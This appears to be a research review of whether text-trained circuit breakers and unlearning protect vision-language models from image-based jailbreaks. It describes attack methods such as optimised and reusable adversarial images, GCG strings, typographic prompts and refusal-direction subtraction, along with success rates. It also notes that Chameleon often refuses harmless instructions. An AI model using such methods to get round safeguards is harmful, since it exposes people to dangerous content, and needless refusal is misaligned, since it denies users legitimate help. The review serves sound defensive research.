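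In the same paper, Rando and colleagues tested the circuit breaker more directly by subtracting Chameleon's refusal direction from its activations, which nearly eliminates refusals. The most successful version of this attack got harmful answers to 65 of the 80 requests from the undefended model, but only 4 from the defended one. At least 45 of the defended model's replies were neither harmful nor refusals, so the circuit breaker itself seems to have prevented harmful answers. But this attack used text prompts. Nobody has combined it with an image to test whether the circuit breaker still prevents harmful answers when refusals are suppressed.

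The researchers add in a footnote that the method failed to find a refusal direction when they used image inputs. They give no details, so this may have been a technical problem. But the result doesn't fit well with the idea that early fusion makes a model represent text and images in the same way, or with the later studies that found a shared refusal direction for text and images in other models.

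### Garbled answers

Some replies counted as "neither" are harmless answers that miss the point of the request. Others are gibberish, and how a study treats gibberish can change its result.

The AI judges sometimes misclassified gibberish as a successful jailbreak. For the circuit-breaker models, Rando and colleagues therefore counted a reply as a failed jailbreak if it contained more than 15 special characters, not including common punctuation such as commas and full stops.

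Some correction of this kind was necessary, because a string of symbols is no use to an attacker, but the rule is crude and can err both ways. Working code easily contains more than 15 brackets, slashes and other symbols, so the rule could throw out a harmful answer written as code. Gibberish made of ordinary letters, such as the same word fragment repeated over and over, would pass the rule, and the judge might still label it harmful. The researchers applied the rule only to the defended model, so any harmful answers it wrongly removed would make the defence look better than it was.

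The paper doesn't report how many replies the rule removed, but the counts give a rough upper limit on the true success rate. If all 27 "neither" replies to the token-weight images were harmful answers that the rule had wrongly discarded, the success rate would be 27 out of 80, or 34%, less than half of the undefended model's 71%. For the embedding images, the same assumption gives 28 out of 79, or 35%. The limit is rough because a discarded reply could also be among the refusals. So even on a very unfavourable reading, the text-only breaker stopped a good share of the image attacks.

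The same exercise weakens the text results much more. If all 42 "neither" replies to GCG were harmful, the rate would be 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, almost the same as the 63.8% on the undefended model. This is very unlikely, since circuit breakers are known to produce gibberish under attack, but it shows how much of the measured protection against GCG depends on how garbled output is counted.

Zou and colleagues avoided most of this problem on LLaVA-NeXT by having people label all the replies. People can recognise a nonsense reply, and 133 pairs are few enough to label by hand. However, the paper gives no rule for labelling a reply that starts with some usable instructions and then breaks down.

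The garbled output also makes it unclear whether Chameleon was still usable with the circuit breaker. A model that produced nonsense for every prompt with a picture would also have an attack success rate of zero. Rando and colleagues say that circuit breakers often make models unusable, but report no scores for the defended Chameleon on harmless tasks, with or without images. The risk of making the model unusable is greater when the circuit breaker is trained only on text, because its retain set contains no images.

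The worst version of this worry, that the defended model lost the ability to write sentences whenever it received a picture, is probably wrong. The judge classified its responses to 51 to 53 of the requests with an attack image as refusals. With no attack, the defended model treated the 80 requests much as the undefended model did. But all of these requests were harmful. A few hundred harmless questions about ordinary photos would settle the matter, and the experiment didn't include them.

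### One image for many requests

An attacker would prefer a single image that works with any request. Rando and colleagues optimised such images on 1, 10 or 20 of the requests they had set aside, then tried each image on the 80 test requests. They did the same with GCG strings. The table shows the number of harmful answers out of 80 without and with the circuit breaker.

| Requests used to make the attack | Token-weight image | Embedding image | GCG string |
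|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 14 → 1 |
| 10 | 43 → 3 | 58 → 5 | 40 → 4 |
| 20 | 41 → 1 | 58 → 8 | 37 → 1 |

The circuit breaker stopped most of these attacks too, but one image got harmful answers to 8 of the 80 requests (10.0%), which equals the best result of any text attack in the experiment. The best reused image did better than the best reused text string, but when attacks were made for each request, text did better than images. These results suggest that images and text are roughly equally hard to stop, as the argument for transfer predicts.

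The reused image also reveals a weakness in the per-request test. That one image worked on 8 requests, so a thorough search for the best image for each request should have found at least 8 successes, but the search with the same stand-in found 3. Some of the difference may be luck, since the model's replies are partly random, but the per-request search evidently missed images that work. The 3.8% figure is therefore better read as the result of this search than as an upper limit for image attacks.

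The trend over successive requests supports the same conclusion. On the undefended model, the embedding image stopped improving after 10 requests, at 58 successes. On the defended model, its successes rose from 0 to 5 to 8 and might have kept rising if the researchers had set aside more than 20 requests, though these numbers are small. The paper doesn't specify whether they made the reusable images on the defended model, as they did the per-request ones. If they made them on the undefended model, the 10.0% result came from an attack that wasn't aimed at the circuit breaker.

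### How far the Chameleon result reaches

The two experiments differ in nearly everything apart from the general method of defence.

| | LLaVA-NeXT | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the breaker | Text and images | Text only |
| How images enter the model | Adapter | Early fusion |
| Requests tested | 133, which refer to the image | 80, stated fully in text |
| Limit on changes to the image | 32 out of 255 per colour value | None |
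| Harmful answers with no attack or defence | 77.4% | 2.5% |
| Who judged the replies | People | AI judges, plus the rule on special characters |

LLaVA-NeXT's circuit breaker was trained on data that included images, so its result can't make up for the weaknesses of the Chameleon result. The Chameleon result also doesn't show how LLaVA-NeXT would have performed with text-only training. The evidence that protection transfers from text to images therefore comes from one model, the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon.

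Chameleon was also unusually cautious. It refused 62 of the 80 harmful requests with no attack, and Rando and colleagues found that it often refuses harmless instructions too. The high refusal counts suggest that when an attack on such a model fails, the model goes back to refusing. LLaVA-NeXT lacked this tendency. A text-only circuit breaker on a permissive model would have to stop many more harmful answers by itself, and it might do worse.

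All 80 requests were complete in text, so the circuit breaker could have been triggered by harmful words in the prompt, which resemble its training data, as well as by the harmful answer. The experiment did not test typographic images or pictures that supply part of the meaning. The LLaVA-NeXT test was more demanding in this respect because its prompts referred to the pictures.

The attack also targeted only the first words of the reply. It was optimised on the defended model to make an agreeable opening more likely, but it did not target the model's representations, which are what a circuit breaker changes. Such an attack can produce the agreeable opening and still fail to get a harmful answer, because the circuit breaker can trigger later in the reply. Rando and colleagues themselves propose that future attacks target activations as well as outputs.

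Finally, the paper describes its method only as a circuit breaker optimised on text, and doesn't give the layers, training data, loss weights or length of training. Such choices can matter a great deal, as the differences between versions of the defended Llama-3-8B suggest. Without these details, other researchers can't tell whether text-only training transfers in general or whether this configuration happened to suit Chameleon.

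### Later tests

This result is narrow and needs replication, but nobody seems to have replicated it. Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no second test of a text-only circuit breaker against images, either on Chameleon or on a newer model, and no paper that uses one as a baseline on a current vision-language model. The searches weren't exhaustive, so they may have missed a test reported in an appendix.

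Researchers still use circuit breakers as a baseline. For instance, the 2026 paper on AnchorRep compared its method with them in detail, but only against text attacks.

Studies of image attacks have mostly compared defences other than circuit breakers. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) examines a closely related question, how much of the safety of Vicuna-7B, a text-only model, remains when developers build a vision-language model on it. It tests both optimised and typographic images. Its baselines are CMRM, which shifts image representations back towards text, and two image encoders trained to give attacked and clean pictures similar representations. It does not include a text-only circuit breaker, though one would have fitted the comparison.

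A lack of materials can't fully explain the gap. Gray Swan AI, the company where several of the circuit-breaker researchers worked, publicly released a defended LLaVA model, *llava-v1.6-mistral-7b-hf-RR*. Its page showed five downloads in one month. Outside researchers could use this model to repeat the attack with optimised images, or to measure how often harmless photos produce garbled replies. If its training followed the paper's recipe, which mixed text and images, tests of it can't show whether text-only training protects against image attacks. To test that, someone would have to train a new circuit breaker on text alone, which takes little computing power.

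The most recent evidence on leading models concerns ordinary safety training. Azulay and colleagues hid harmful instructions in a cipher made of visual symbols and compared it with an equivalent text cipher. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded 40.9% of the time and the text cipher 10.7%. They conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to harmful intent in images. A circuit breaker might do better, because it can act on the decoded answer however the request arrived. Chameleon's 80 requests were plainly worded, so they don't test this.

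## Whether the model's design decides how far text training reaches

Only one experiment has used images to attack a circuit breaker trained only on text, and it tested an early-fusion model, Chameleon. The closest evidence on other designs comes from unlearning studies, in which researchers train a model on text to stop giving certain answers and then ask for those answers with images. Nearly all of these studies use gradient ascent or preference losses, which make particular replies less likely. None uses rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, so they are an imperfect guide to how circuit breakers would perform.

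Results conflict on whether text training carries over to images. It mostly has when researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests, but it has carried over poorly when they trained models to forget facts.

### Unlearning on text alone in LLaVA

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their bottleneck argument, that every input has to pass through the language model, on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. The latter is also called LLaVA-NeXT, and Zou and colleagues defended the same model with circuit breakers. Chakraborty and colleagues froze the image encoder and the projection layer and trained low-rank adapters in the language model alone, using a loss with three parts:

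L = −0.5·L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is the negative log-probability of a harmful reply to a harmful request, and L_refuse is the same quantity for a refusal. The minus sign in front of L_harm means that training raises it, which is why the method is called gradient ascent. If a token's probability falls from 50% to 1%, its contribution to L_harm rises from 0.69 to 4.6. L_keep measures how far the model's predictions on harmless questions have moved from the original model's predictions.

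The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of written requests and answers. The researchers then tested the models on two sets of image attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs perturbed images with text that never names the harmful thing and refers only to "the objects in the image". JailBreakV is a mixed collection of jailbreaks that combine images and text. The table gives the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5, judged by LlamaGuard, after different kinds of training.

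| Training | Written requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 |
| Refusal training on FigStep images | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 |
| Refusal training on JailBreakV images | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 |

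Text-only unlearning brought the success rates of both image attacks below 8% on both models, whether LlamaGuard or keyword matching judged the replies. Three volunteers who didn't know which model had written each reply found a similar drop on Jailbreak in Pieces, from 92.0% to 7.7%.

LLaVA-1.5 also kept its ability to answer ordinary questions about pictures. Its accuracy was 68.2% before training and 68.5% after, although the harmless training examples contained no images. A text-only circuit breaker's retain set also contains no images, so this result slightly eases the concern that it would garble replies to harmless photos.

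### Do images in the training set help?

Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that adding images to the training data doesn't help, because unlearning on FigStep did worse than unlearning on text and took over six times as long. But FigStep is a small set of typographic images that covers fewer kinds of harm, and they attribute the worse results to this. Refusal training on the more varied JailBreakV images did nearly as well as unlearning on text. These results support the paper's more modest claim that covering many harms matters more than including images, but they can't show that images add nothing.

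Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, ran a fairer comparison. To keep the harms the same while varying the form, they wrote each example from VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe questions about images, in three ways: the image with its question, the image with only a generic prompt, and a version with a written description in place of the image. They trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent, and gave each model a combined score for suppressing unsafe answers and keeping safe ones.

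On LLaVA-1.5, training on text alone scored 0.575 and training on the original image-text pairs scored 0.524. Converting some examples to text and leaving the rest with their images scored 0.847. The method used gradients to choose which examples to convert, but choosing at random scored 0.826, so nearly all of the gain came from mixing. Text worked better than images alone for suppressing unsafe answers, but the model also needed some images, partly because training only on text weakened its use of visual evidence.

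### The same loss on three designs

Balaji and colleagues applied the loss from Chakraborty and colleagues, with the same weights, to three adapter-based models: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP with its 32-token channel, and IDEFICS with its added cross-attention layers.

To measure transfer from text to images, they trained on 1,500 harmful text examples and tested on the 500 typographic images in FigStep. To measure transfer from images to text, they trained on 1,500 attacks from JailBreakV and tested on 72 written requests. The table shows the attack success rate before and after training.

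| Model | FigStep, keywords | FigStep, LlamaGuard | Written requests, keywords | Written requests, LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6% → 0.9% | 33.8% → 0.4% | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6% → 4.4% | 12.4% → 0.0% | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 92.6% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 100% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

The model's design made no visible difference to how well text training carried over to images, because all three models ended close to zero under both judges. IDEFICS adds little to this result, since LlamaGuard had flagged only 0.3% of its replies as unsafe before training. That may be because IDEFICS couldn't read or follow the requests in the pictures.

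The designs gave different results only in the other direction. After training, LlamaGuard flagged 10 of LLaVA's 72 replies, 7 of IDEFICS's and 2 of InstructBLIP's. Balaji and colleagues explain this by how tightly each design ties images to text. In their account, InstructBLIP's narrow channel forces the two together, while LLaVA lets the language model process them separately. This is plausible, but three models and 72 requests are too few to establish it, especially as the models also have different image encoders.

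The paper concludes that transfer is stronger from text to images than from images to text, but some of this asymmetry may arise because the two tests weren't equally hard. The written requests came in six styles, including fiction and unfinished sentences, whereas FigStep uses one.

### Which component has to change

Balaji and colleagues also varied which part of the model they trained: the image encoder, the component that connects it to the language model, the language model, or the last two together. Only runs that changed the language model had any effect on the kind of input not used in training. Training the connecting component as well didn't consistently help, and on IDEFICS it made transfer worse.

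This agrees with the bottleneck argument but supports it less than it seems to, because the researchers made the comparison only for training on images and testing on text. A text-only request gives LLaVA's image encoder and projector nothing to process, so retraining them couldn't have changed the reply. A comparison that trained on text and tested on images would be more useful, but in that direction the researchers trained only the language model.

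Training only the connecting component cut successful attacks with images by 95% on IDEFICS, 36% on LLaVA and 7% on InstructBLIP, but had no effect on attacks with written requests. A developer who trained IDEFICS this way and tested it only with images would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

### More varied typographic images

FigStep's images all share one style, so the text-trained models may have learned to refuse only that kind of picture rather than harmful requests in pictures generally. Balaji and colleagues therefore made 90 new typographic images in 11 styles, including role play, academic framing, other languages and encoded text. They did not retrain any models.

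Between 58% and 69% of the replies contained no refusal phrase. LlamaGuard flagged 16.3% of LLaVA's replies as unsafe, 19.2% of InstructBLIP's and 39.4% of IDEFICS's. These rates are much higher than the near-zero rates on FigStep.

The paper overstates this result by describing it as the recovery of most of the behaviour that unlearning had removed. It gives no results for the same images before unlearning, so the reduction from unlearning could still be large. A reply without a refusal phrase also doesn't show that the behaviour has returned, because the reply may be gibberish, and some of the academic wordings could get a harmless answer. The size of the test is unclear too, since nearly all the published percentages match whole numbers out of 104 and not out of 90.

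LlamaGuard's habit of missing unsafe replies points the other way. In the sample that people labelled, it caught 51% of them, and 90% of the replies it flagged really were unsafe, which allows a rough correction:

true rate ≈ flagged rate × 0.90 / 0.51

For LLaVA this gives 16.3% × 0.90 / 0.51 ≈ 29%. The miss rate is higher, at 74%, for replies written after unlearning. Using that figure raises LLaVA's rate to 56%, but it also gives IDEFICS an impossible 136%, so the miss rate can't be the same for every model. The true rates are uncertain but probably well above the published ones. The FigStep results are more reliable, because keyword matching also found almost nothing there.

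According to human labels, unlearning lowered the attack success rate by about 36 percentage points across the sampled tests.

### LLaVA refused without seeing images differently

Balaji and colleagues studied how the effect spread from text to images by using CKA to compare each model's representations before and after training. A CKA score of 1 means no change in structure. In all three models, the scores stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones. The adapters also changed most in layers 24 to 31.

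LLaVA was unusual in that training on text cut its non-refusals on FigStep from 86% to 1%, yet the CKA score for harmful images was still 0.95. Balaji and colleagues conclude that training had moved the boundary between answering and refusing at the end of the network and left the model's representations of images almost unchanged. That would also explain why the model still answered unfamiliar typographic images, since the harmful content remained available for any input that fell on the answering side of the boundary.

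However, CKA can miss some changes because it subtracts the average before comparing representations. The researchers calculated it separately for each type of input, so if training had pushed the representation of every harmful image the same distance towards refusal, the score would have stayed at 1. Refusal could plausibly spread through such a shift, since much of it depends on a single direction.

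Either way, this mechanism differs from that of a circuit breaker, which deliberately changes representations in the middle layers. The good transfer in LLaVA therefore doesn't show that rerouting would transfer too, and rerouting might not fail on varied images in the same way, because a circuit breaker can also act on the answer. Balaji and colleagues leave representation-based methods and early-fusion models to future work.

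### CrossInf, a repair that trains fewer parts

Balaji and colleagues propose to improve transfer by training only the parts of the language model that matter for both kinds of input. Their method, CrossInf, treats the adapter on each weight matrix in each layer as a separate block. It computes gradients for the training examples and for a small set of examples of the other kind, then scores block b by how strongly it connects the two:

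S_b = Σ |G_other · C⁻¹ · G_trainᵀ|

Each row of G_train and G_other summarises one example's gradient in that block, and C adjusts for the usual size of the training gradients. The sum runs over all pairs of examples. CrossInf then applies the ordinary unlearning loss to the highest-scoring blocks and freezes the rest. Scoring took less than two minutes per model with 100 training examples and 50 of the other kind. A developer who trains on text therefore still needs a few harmful images, but only to choose the blocks.

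With CrossInf at the best setting for each model, LlamaGuard flagged none of the three models' replies to the varied typographic images. It flagged 1 of LLaVA's replies to the 72 written requests, down from 10 without CrossInf.

The results are less clear when measured by keyword matching. The paper reports that non-refusals to the typographic images fell to 47.1% on LLaVA, 13.5% on InstructBLIP and 3.8% on IDEFICS, but these figures use the shares of blocks that did best on this same test. With the shares the paper reports using throughout, the figures are 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%, and InstructBLIP's is higher than the 57.7% it had without CrossInf.

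Some of these non-refusals are harmless. In the paper's examples, LLaVA repeats the question or repeatedly says it doesn't know. But the claim that CrossInf removes the problem depends on LlamaGuard's verdicts, so it needs human review.

### When the target is a fact

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, found nearly the opposite pattern. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, tests whether a model can forget facts about 250 well-known people, landmarks, films and other subjects. Each question has two versions with the same answer. One names the subject, and the other shows a picture and asks, for example, where the person in the image was born. The researchers kept only subjects that the models could recognise by both name and picture, and used different pictures for training and testing.

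The study tested Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision because the two families connect images to language differently. It compared gradient ascent, NPO, training on "I don't know" replies, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer a false answer to the true one. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B before and after NPO on all its weights. "Other facts" are ones the model was supposed to remember about related subjects.

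| Trained on | Asked with | Target facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1% → 49.8% | 82.3% → 67.4% |
| Text | Images | 82.6% → 71.0% | 80.8% → 68.9% |
| Images | Images | 82.6% → 45.2% | 80.8% → 66.1% |
| Images | Text | 85.1% → 62.9% | 82.3% → 69.8% |

Because the starting points differ, it helps to work out what share of its original accuracy the model lost. After training on text, the losses on the target facts were:

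text questions: (85.1 − 49.8) / 85.1 = 41.5%

image questions: (82.6 − 71.0) / 82.6 = 14.0%

About a third of the effect carried over from text to images. For training on images, the same calculation gives 45.3% for images and 26.1% for text, so more than half carried over. Transfer from text to images was weaker than the reverse for all four methods, whether the researchers trained every weight or only low-rank adapters. It was also the weaker direction in the larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

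The results on other facts make the text-to-image result look even worse. On image questions, accuracy fell by 11.6 points on the target facts and by 11.9 points on facts the model should have kept. The whole effect on images could therefore be general damage, with no transfer of the intended forgetting. Across the eight versions trained on text, the drop on the target facts exceeded the drop on the others by at most 2.6 points. In the opposite direction, the difference reached 10.9 points.

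In one of the paper's examples, after text-only NPO on all its weights, the model was asked where Taylor Swift was born. It replied that it didn't know the exact location when the question used her name, but gave the right answer when shown her picture.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of loss probably isn't the reason. UNLINK-VL included both gradient ascent and training on refusals, the main parts of the loss in the harm studies, and neither carried over well.

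Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *CLEAR*. They trained a LLaVA model on invented biographies and generated portraits of 200 fictitious authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. One of their methods, LLMU, uses essentially the same three-part loss as Chakraborty and colleagues, with "I don't know" in place of a refusal. Lower scores on their measure indicate better forgetting. The model scored 0.35 before unlearning, and a model that had never seen those authors scored 0.19. After LLMU on text alone, the score was 0.40, so the model seemed to have forgotten nothing. LLMU on images alone gave 0.37, and on both gave 0.33.

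Similar losses on similar types of model thus stopped harmful answers to images but didn't remove facts about people. The most likely explanation is that refusal transfers more easily than forgetting. The same behaviour suits every harmful request, and LLaVA's language model had already learned to refuse, so slightly shifting the boundary between answering and refusing can cover thousands of requests. To forget one author, the model has to identify the person in the picture, withhold facts about that person, and keep answering questions about everyone else.

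Dontsov and colleagues make a related criticism, that the test used by Chakraborty and colleagues doesn't distinguish suppressing harmful output from erasing knowledge. This is fair if the aim is to protect someone's privacy, but for a jailbreak defence, suppression is enough as long as it lasts.

The two kinds of test also use different kinds of image. FigStep's images contain the harmful request in words, so a model that can read them gets the same words it saw in training. UNLINK-VL's images show a face or a building, and the name appears nowhere. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that models recall only about half as many facts about a subject when they have to rely on its picture, so the link from a picture to a fact is evidently less direct than the link from a name.

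This can't be the whole explanation, because Jailbreak in Pieces also shows harmful objects without naming them, and text-only unlearning stopped most of those attacks. The text in those prompts may have helped. Asking how to make everything in a picture is suspicious whatever the picture shows, so a model could learn to refuse without recognising the objects. Pairing the same text with pictures of harmless objects would test whether this happened. For facts, the missing test is to show the model a picture of the written name. If forgetting carried over to the words "Taylor Swift" in an image but not to her face, the obstacle would be recognising the face.

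### Does the design explain any of it?

How a model takes in images could affect at what point in its processing it recognises them, and therefore which parts of the language model it can use. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) studied this by comparing 14 vision-language models with the text-only models they were built on, or with the same model given text where no separate text-only model existed. It counted only questions where the model had correctly identified the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the factual questions correctly, against 30% for its language model. The figures were 31% and 36% for Llama-3.2-Vision, and 28% and 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemma 3 12B, which Google trained on images and text together, scored 40% with both images and text.

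Language models look up facts about a name in their early layers. In the LLaVA models, a usable representation of the pictured subject formed only in the middle to late layers, after that lookup. Copying the language model's early-layer outputs for the name into the LLaVA models recovered 35% of the missing accuracy, while copying them to random positions recovered 16%. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, the subject was recognisable from the start, and both models used the same early layers for pictures as for names.

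This explanation fits CLEAR's results on LLaVA well, because text training that changes the early lookup would miss a fact that the model finds by another path. It fits UNLINK-VL's results badly, because if Qwen3-VL looks up pictured subjects in the same layers as named ones, as its predecessor Qwen2.5-VL does, text-only forgetting should have carried over to images. Either Qwen3-VL works differently or using the same layers isn't enough for forgetting to carry over.

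Whether a model first learned a fact from text or images may matter more than the model's design. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B the names of 100 invented people, using either written descriptions or portraits. A model trained on descriptions named everyone from a new description but only about 35% from a portrait. A model trained on portraits named everyone from a new portrait and 62% to 68% from a description. Larger versions of Gemma were more accurate overall, but about the same share of what they learned carried over between text and images.

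Wen and colleagues then made the models unlearn the names by training them on wrong ones. If a model had learned a name from text, unlearning with text lowered its accuracy on text and portrait questions about equally. If it had learned the name from portraits, unlearning with text lowered its accuracy on text questions but barely lowered it on portrait questions.

This could account for much of the disagreement. LLaVA got nearly all its knowledge of how to do harm from the text used to train its language model, so training on text is the right way to suppress that knowledge. Qwen3-VL was probably trained on many images of famous people paired with facts about them, and text-only training would leave in place what it learned from those pairs. No study has tested this explanation directly, and the experiment with Gemma covered only names.

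It would also complicate the case for early fusion. Training on images from the start may help a text-only defence by encouraging shared representations, but it also lets the model learn harmful things from images. The Chameleon result can't show which effect is stronger, because all the requests in that test were written in text.

The model's design explains less than Balaji and colleagues suggest. Their three designs behaved alike from text to images, the direction that matters for a text-trained defence. Two other studies used nearly the same loss on LLaVA and got opposite results, depending on whether the target was harm or a fact.

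### The same answer by another route

UNLINK-VL is a bigger problem for circuit breakers than for refusal training, because it challenges the idea that a defence trained on the answer works however the question is asked. Taylor Swift's birthplace is the same text whether the question includes her name or her picture, but a model trained not to give that answer to one version of the question could still give it to the other.

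A circuit breaker might do better for two reasons. First, the unlearning examples always contained the name next to the fact, so the model could learn to withhold the fact only when it saw the name. Zou and colleagues deleted the request from some of their training examples, so the breaker had to respond to the answer itself. Second, harmful instructions run to hundreds of words, while a birthplace takes only two or three and gives a breaker almost no time to trigger.

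CLEAR contains the only test here of a loss that acts on representations, as circuit breakers do. Dontsov and colleagues applied RMU, the forerunner of circuit breakers, using only text. The forgetting score fell from 0.35 to 0.02, so the disruption reached the image tests. But the score for authors the model should have remembered also fell, from 0.51 to 0.01. They used the same settings for every method, and RMU is known to need careful tuning, so a better-tuned version might have been more selective. The result suggests that training on text can disrupt how a model handles images, but that it may be hard to confine the disruption to the right ones.

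## Harms and uses that the training data did not cover

Supporters and critics of text-only training agree that a circuit breaker protects only against harms that its training set describes. So when a model with a circuit breaker gives a harmful answer to an image, either the training set didn't cover that harm, or it did and the breaker failed because the request came as an image.

When an image attack gets past a circuit breaker, the training data may not have covered that kind of harm, or the defence may not carry over from text to images. Repeating the request with the image's content written out in words can show which is the cause. If the written version also gets through, the gap is in coverage, and better training text can fix it. If the circuit breaker stops the written version, the problem is the image format, and fixing it may require images in the training set.

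### Six categories of harm

Zou and colleagues split their harmful set into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. Protection was strongest in the category a model was trained on. In other categories, it depended largely on how similar they were to the trained one. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, gave more protection in other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less on Mistral-7B. Broad categories may also have had more varied examples, which could partly explain their advantage.

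These tests used only text, but some harms hardly ever occur without an image. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to judge people from their appearance, for instance whether someone was suitable for a job. The best model avoided such judgements only 51.3% of the time. Other images showed passwords or private information that the model shouldn't repeat. The harmful answer might be "the man on the left" or a string of characters. A collection of harmful text is unlikely to contain such answers, so a circuit breaker trained only on text would probably miss them.

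### Translation as a comparison

Translating a request changes its form but not the harm, so translation is a useful comparison with images. Zou and colleagues translated requests into six languages, then translated the replies back into English for judging. The table shows the attack success rate before and after rerouting.

| Language | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 24.8% → 3.3% | 50.7% → 7.4% |
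| Italian | 26.6% → 3.7% | 50.7% → 6.6% |
| Ukrainian | 21.1% → 3.3% | 50.7% → 9.1% |
| Thai | 22.4% → 2.9% | 31.2% → 12.8% |
| Zulu | 4.6% → 2.9% | 6.6% → 3.7% |
| Guarani | 16.2% → 5.0% | 14.5% → 4.1% |

The paper mentions no harmful training examples in languages other than English, but the success rate fell in all six other languages. In one respect this is a harder test than an image attack, because the answer is also in another language. An English prompt with an attack image normally leads to an answer in English, like the training examples.

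Protection weakened somewhat in languages other than English. The defended Llama-3-8B answered 1.2% of plain harmful requests in English and more than twice that share in every other language tested. The defended Mistral-7B answered 12.8% of requests in Thai, compared with 4.9% in English.

When the training set covers the harm, then, protection can mostly survive a change of form. Training against GCG gives similar protection to circuit breakers. These attacks succeeded an average of 4.7% of the time on the version of Mistral-7B trained against GCG, compared with 7.3% on the version with the circuit breaker. Language models also learn all their languages as text, through the same layers, so the comparison with images suits early-fusion models better than adapter-based ones.

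### When neither the image nor the text is harmful alone

Some requests become harmful only when the image and text combine. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of a rooftop with the text "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Each is harmless, but together they suggest that someone may be considering suicide. In the example, the model replies that it's good to try new things.

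Current models handle such pairs badly. Palaskar and colleagues had people label 8,187 pairs, then asked 17 models to classify them. When the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, accuracy was about 90%. When only the combination was unsafe, it fell to between 20% and 55%. On the whole set, the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 74.6, compared with 91 for people. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score out of 100.)

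Newer models do better but still miss many cases. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested models on harmless pictures with harmless captions written on them. GPT-5.5 scored 81.1 on a version of F1 where chance is 50, while six open models scored between 45.9 and 67.3. Asking the open models to describe the picture and the caption separately before judging raised their scores by 17.5 points on average, so they could evidently perceive both parts but often failed to connect them. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested models on sets of images that are harmful only in combination. GPT-5.4 caught 59% of the unsafe sets, Claude Opus 4.6 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71%.

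For CSR-Bench, Liu and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite each image-text pair as a single sentence with the same meaning, which helps to separate the effect of modality from that of coverage. For the 13 models with both results, the average share of safe replies was about 51% with the image and 58% with the sentence, so most of the failures remained when the request was entirely in text. Modality might explain the seven-point difference, but its effect may be smaller if the rewriting made the danger more obvious. *MSTS* (2025) compared image-text prompts with text equivalents on two models and also found more unsafe replies when the prompt included an image.

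These figures describe ordinary safety training. None of these studies tested a circuit breaker.

### Would a text-trained breaker trigger?

That depends on whether the answer is harmful without the picture. In another example from Palaskar and colleagues, the text is a request for the steps that a user "like the one shown" would take, and the model starts to explain how to intercept someone's network traffic. This answer is harmful even without the picture, and it resembles the text that circuit breakers are trained on. A text-trained breaker should trigger if its harmful training data covered cybercrime. If it still didn't trigger, the failure would be in carrying the defence over from text to image inputs.

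Circuit breakers might be especially useful when a user asks for help with something harmful, because models seem to be weakest on these requests. Liu and colleagues scored them separately from requests where the model has to notice a hazard, and 15 of the 16 models did worse on the requests for harmful help. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, replied safely to 40.5% of those requests and 82.9% of the ones with a hazard to notice.

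The rooftop example is different, because encouraging someone to try new things is normally harmless. The retain set consists largely of ordinary conversations, which probably include many such remarks, so training would tend to leave their representations unchanged. Adding the remark to the harmful set would risk garbling replies to people who want to take up a new hobby. Zou and colleagues describe their target as "content the model should *never* produce", which excludes a remark that is usually harmless, so the harmful set would not cover this case.

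Training text could still cover this case in principle, because a token's representation depends on its context. The harmful set could include the same encouragement after someone has written that they are standing on a roof. Nobody seems to have tested whether that training would carry over to images, so that the breaker also reacts to a photo of a roof.

There is some evidence that the model's internal states contain the necessary information. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built groups of four cases by combining a safe and a hazardous scene with requests to describe the scene or act on it. Only acting on the hazardous scene was unsafe. A rule that used only the image or only the text could identify the unsafe case in at most half of the groups. Linear classifiers applied to the models'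 internal states identified it in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for a smaller model.

But classifiers did nearly as well (93.0% and 85.9%) on image and text states that the researchers computed separately and then joined, so the result doesn't show that the models themselves combine the two. When Zhang and colleagues moved their classifiers from one benchmark to another, the scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. A circuit breaker trained on one set of combinations might generalise just as poorly.

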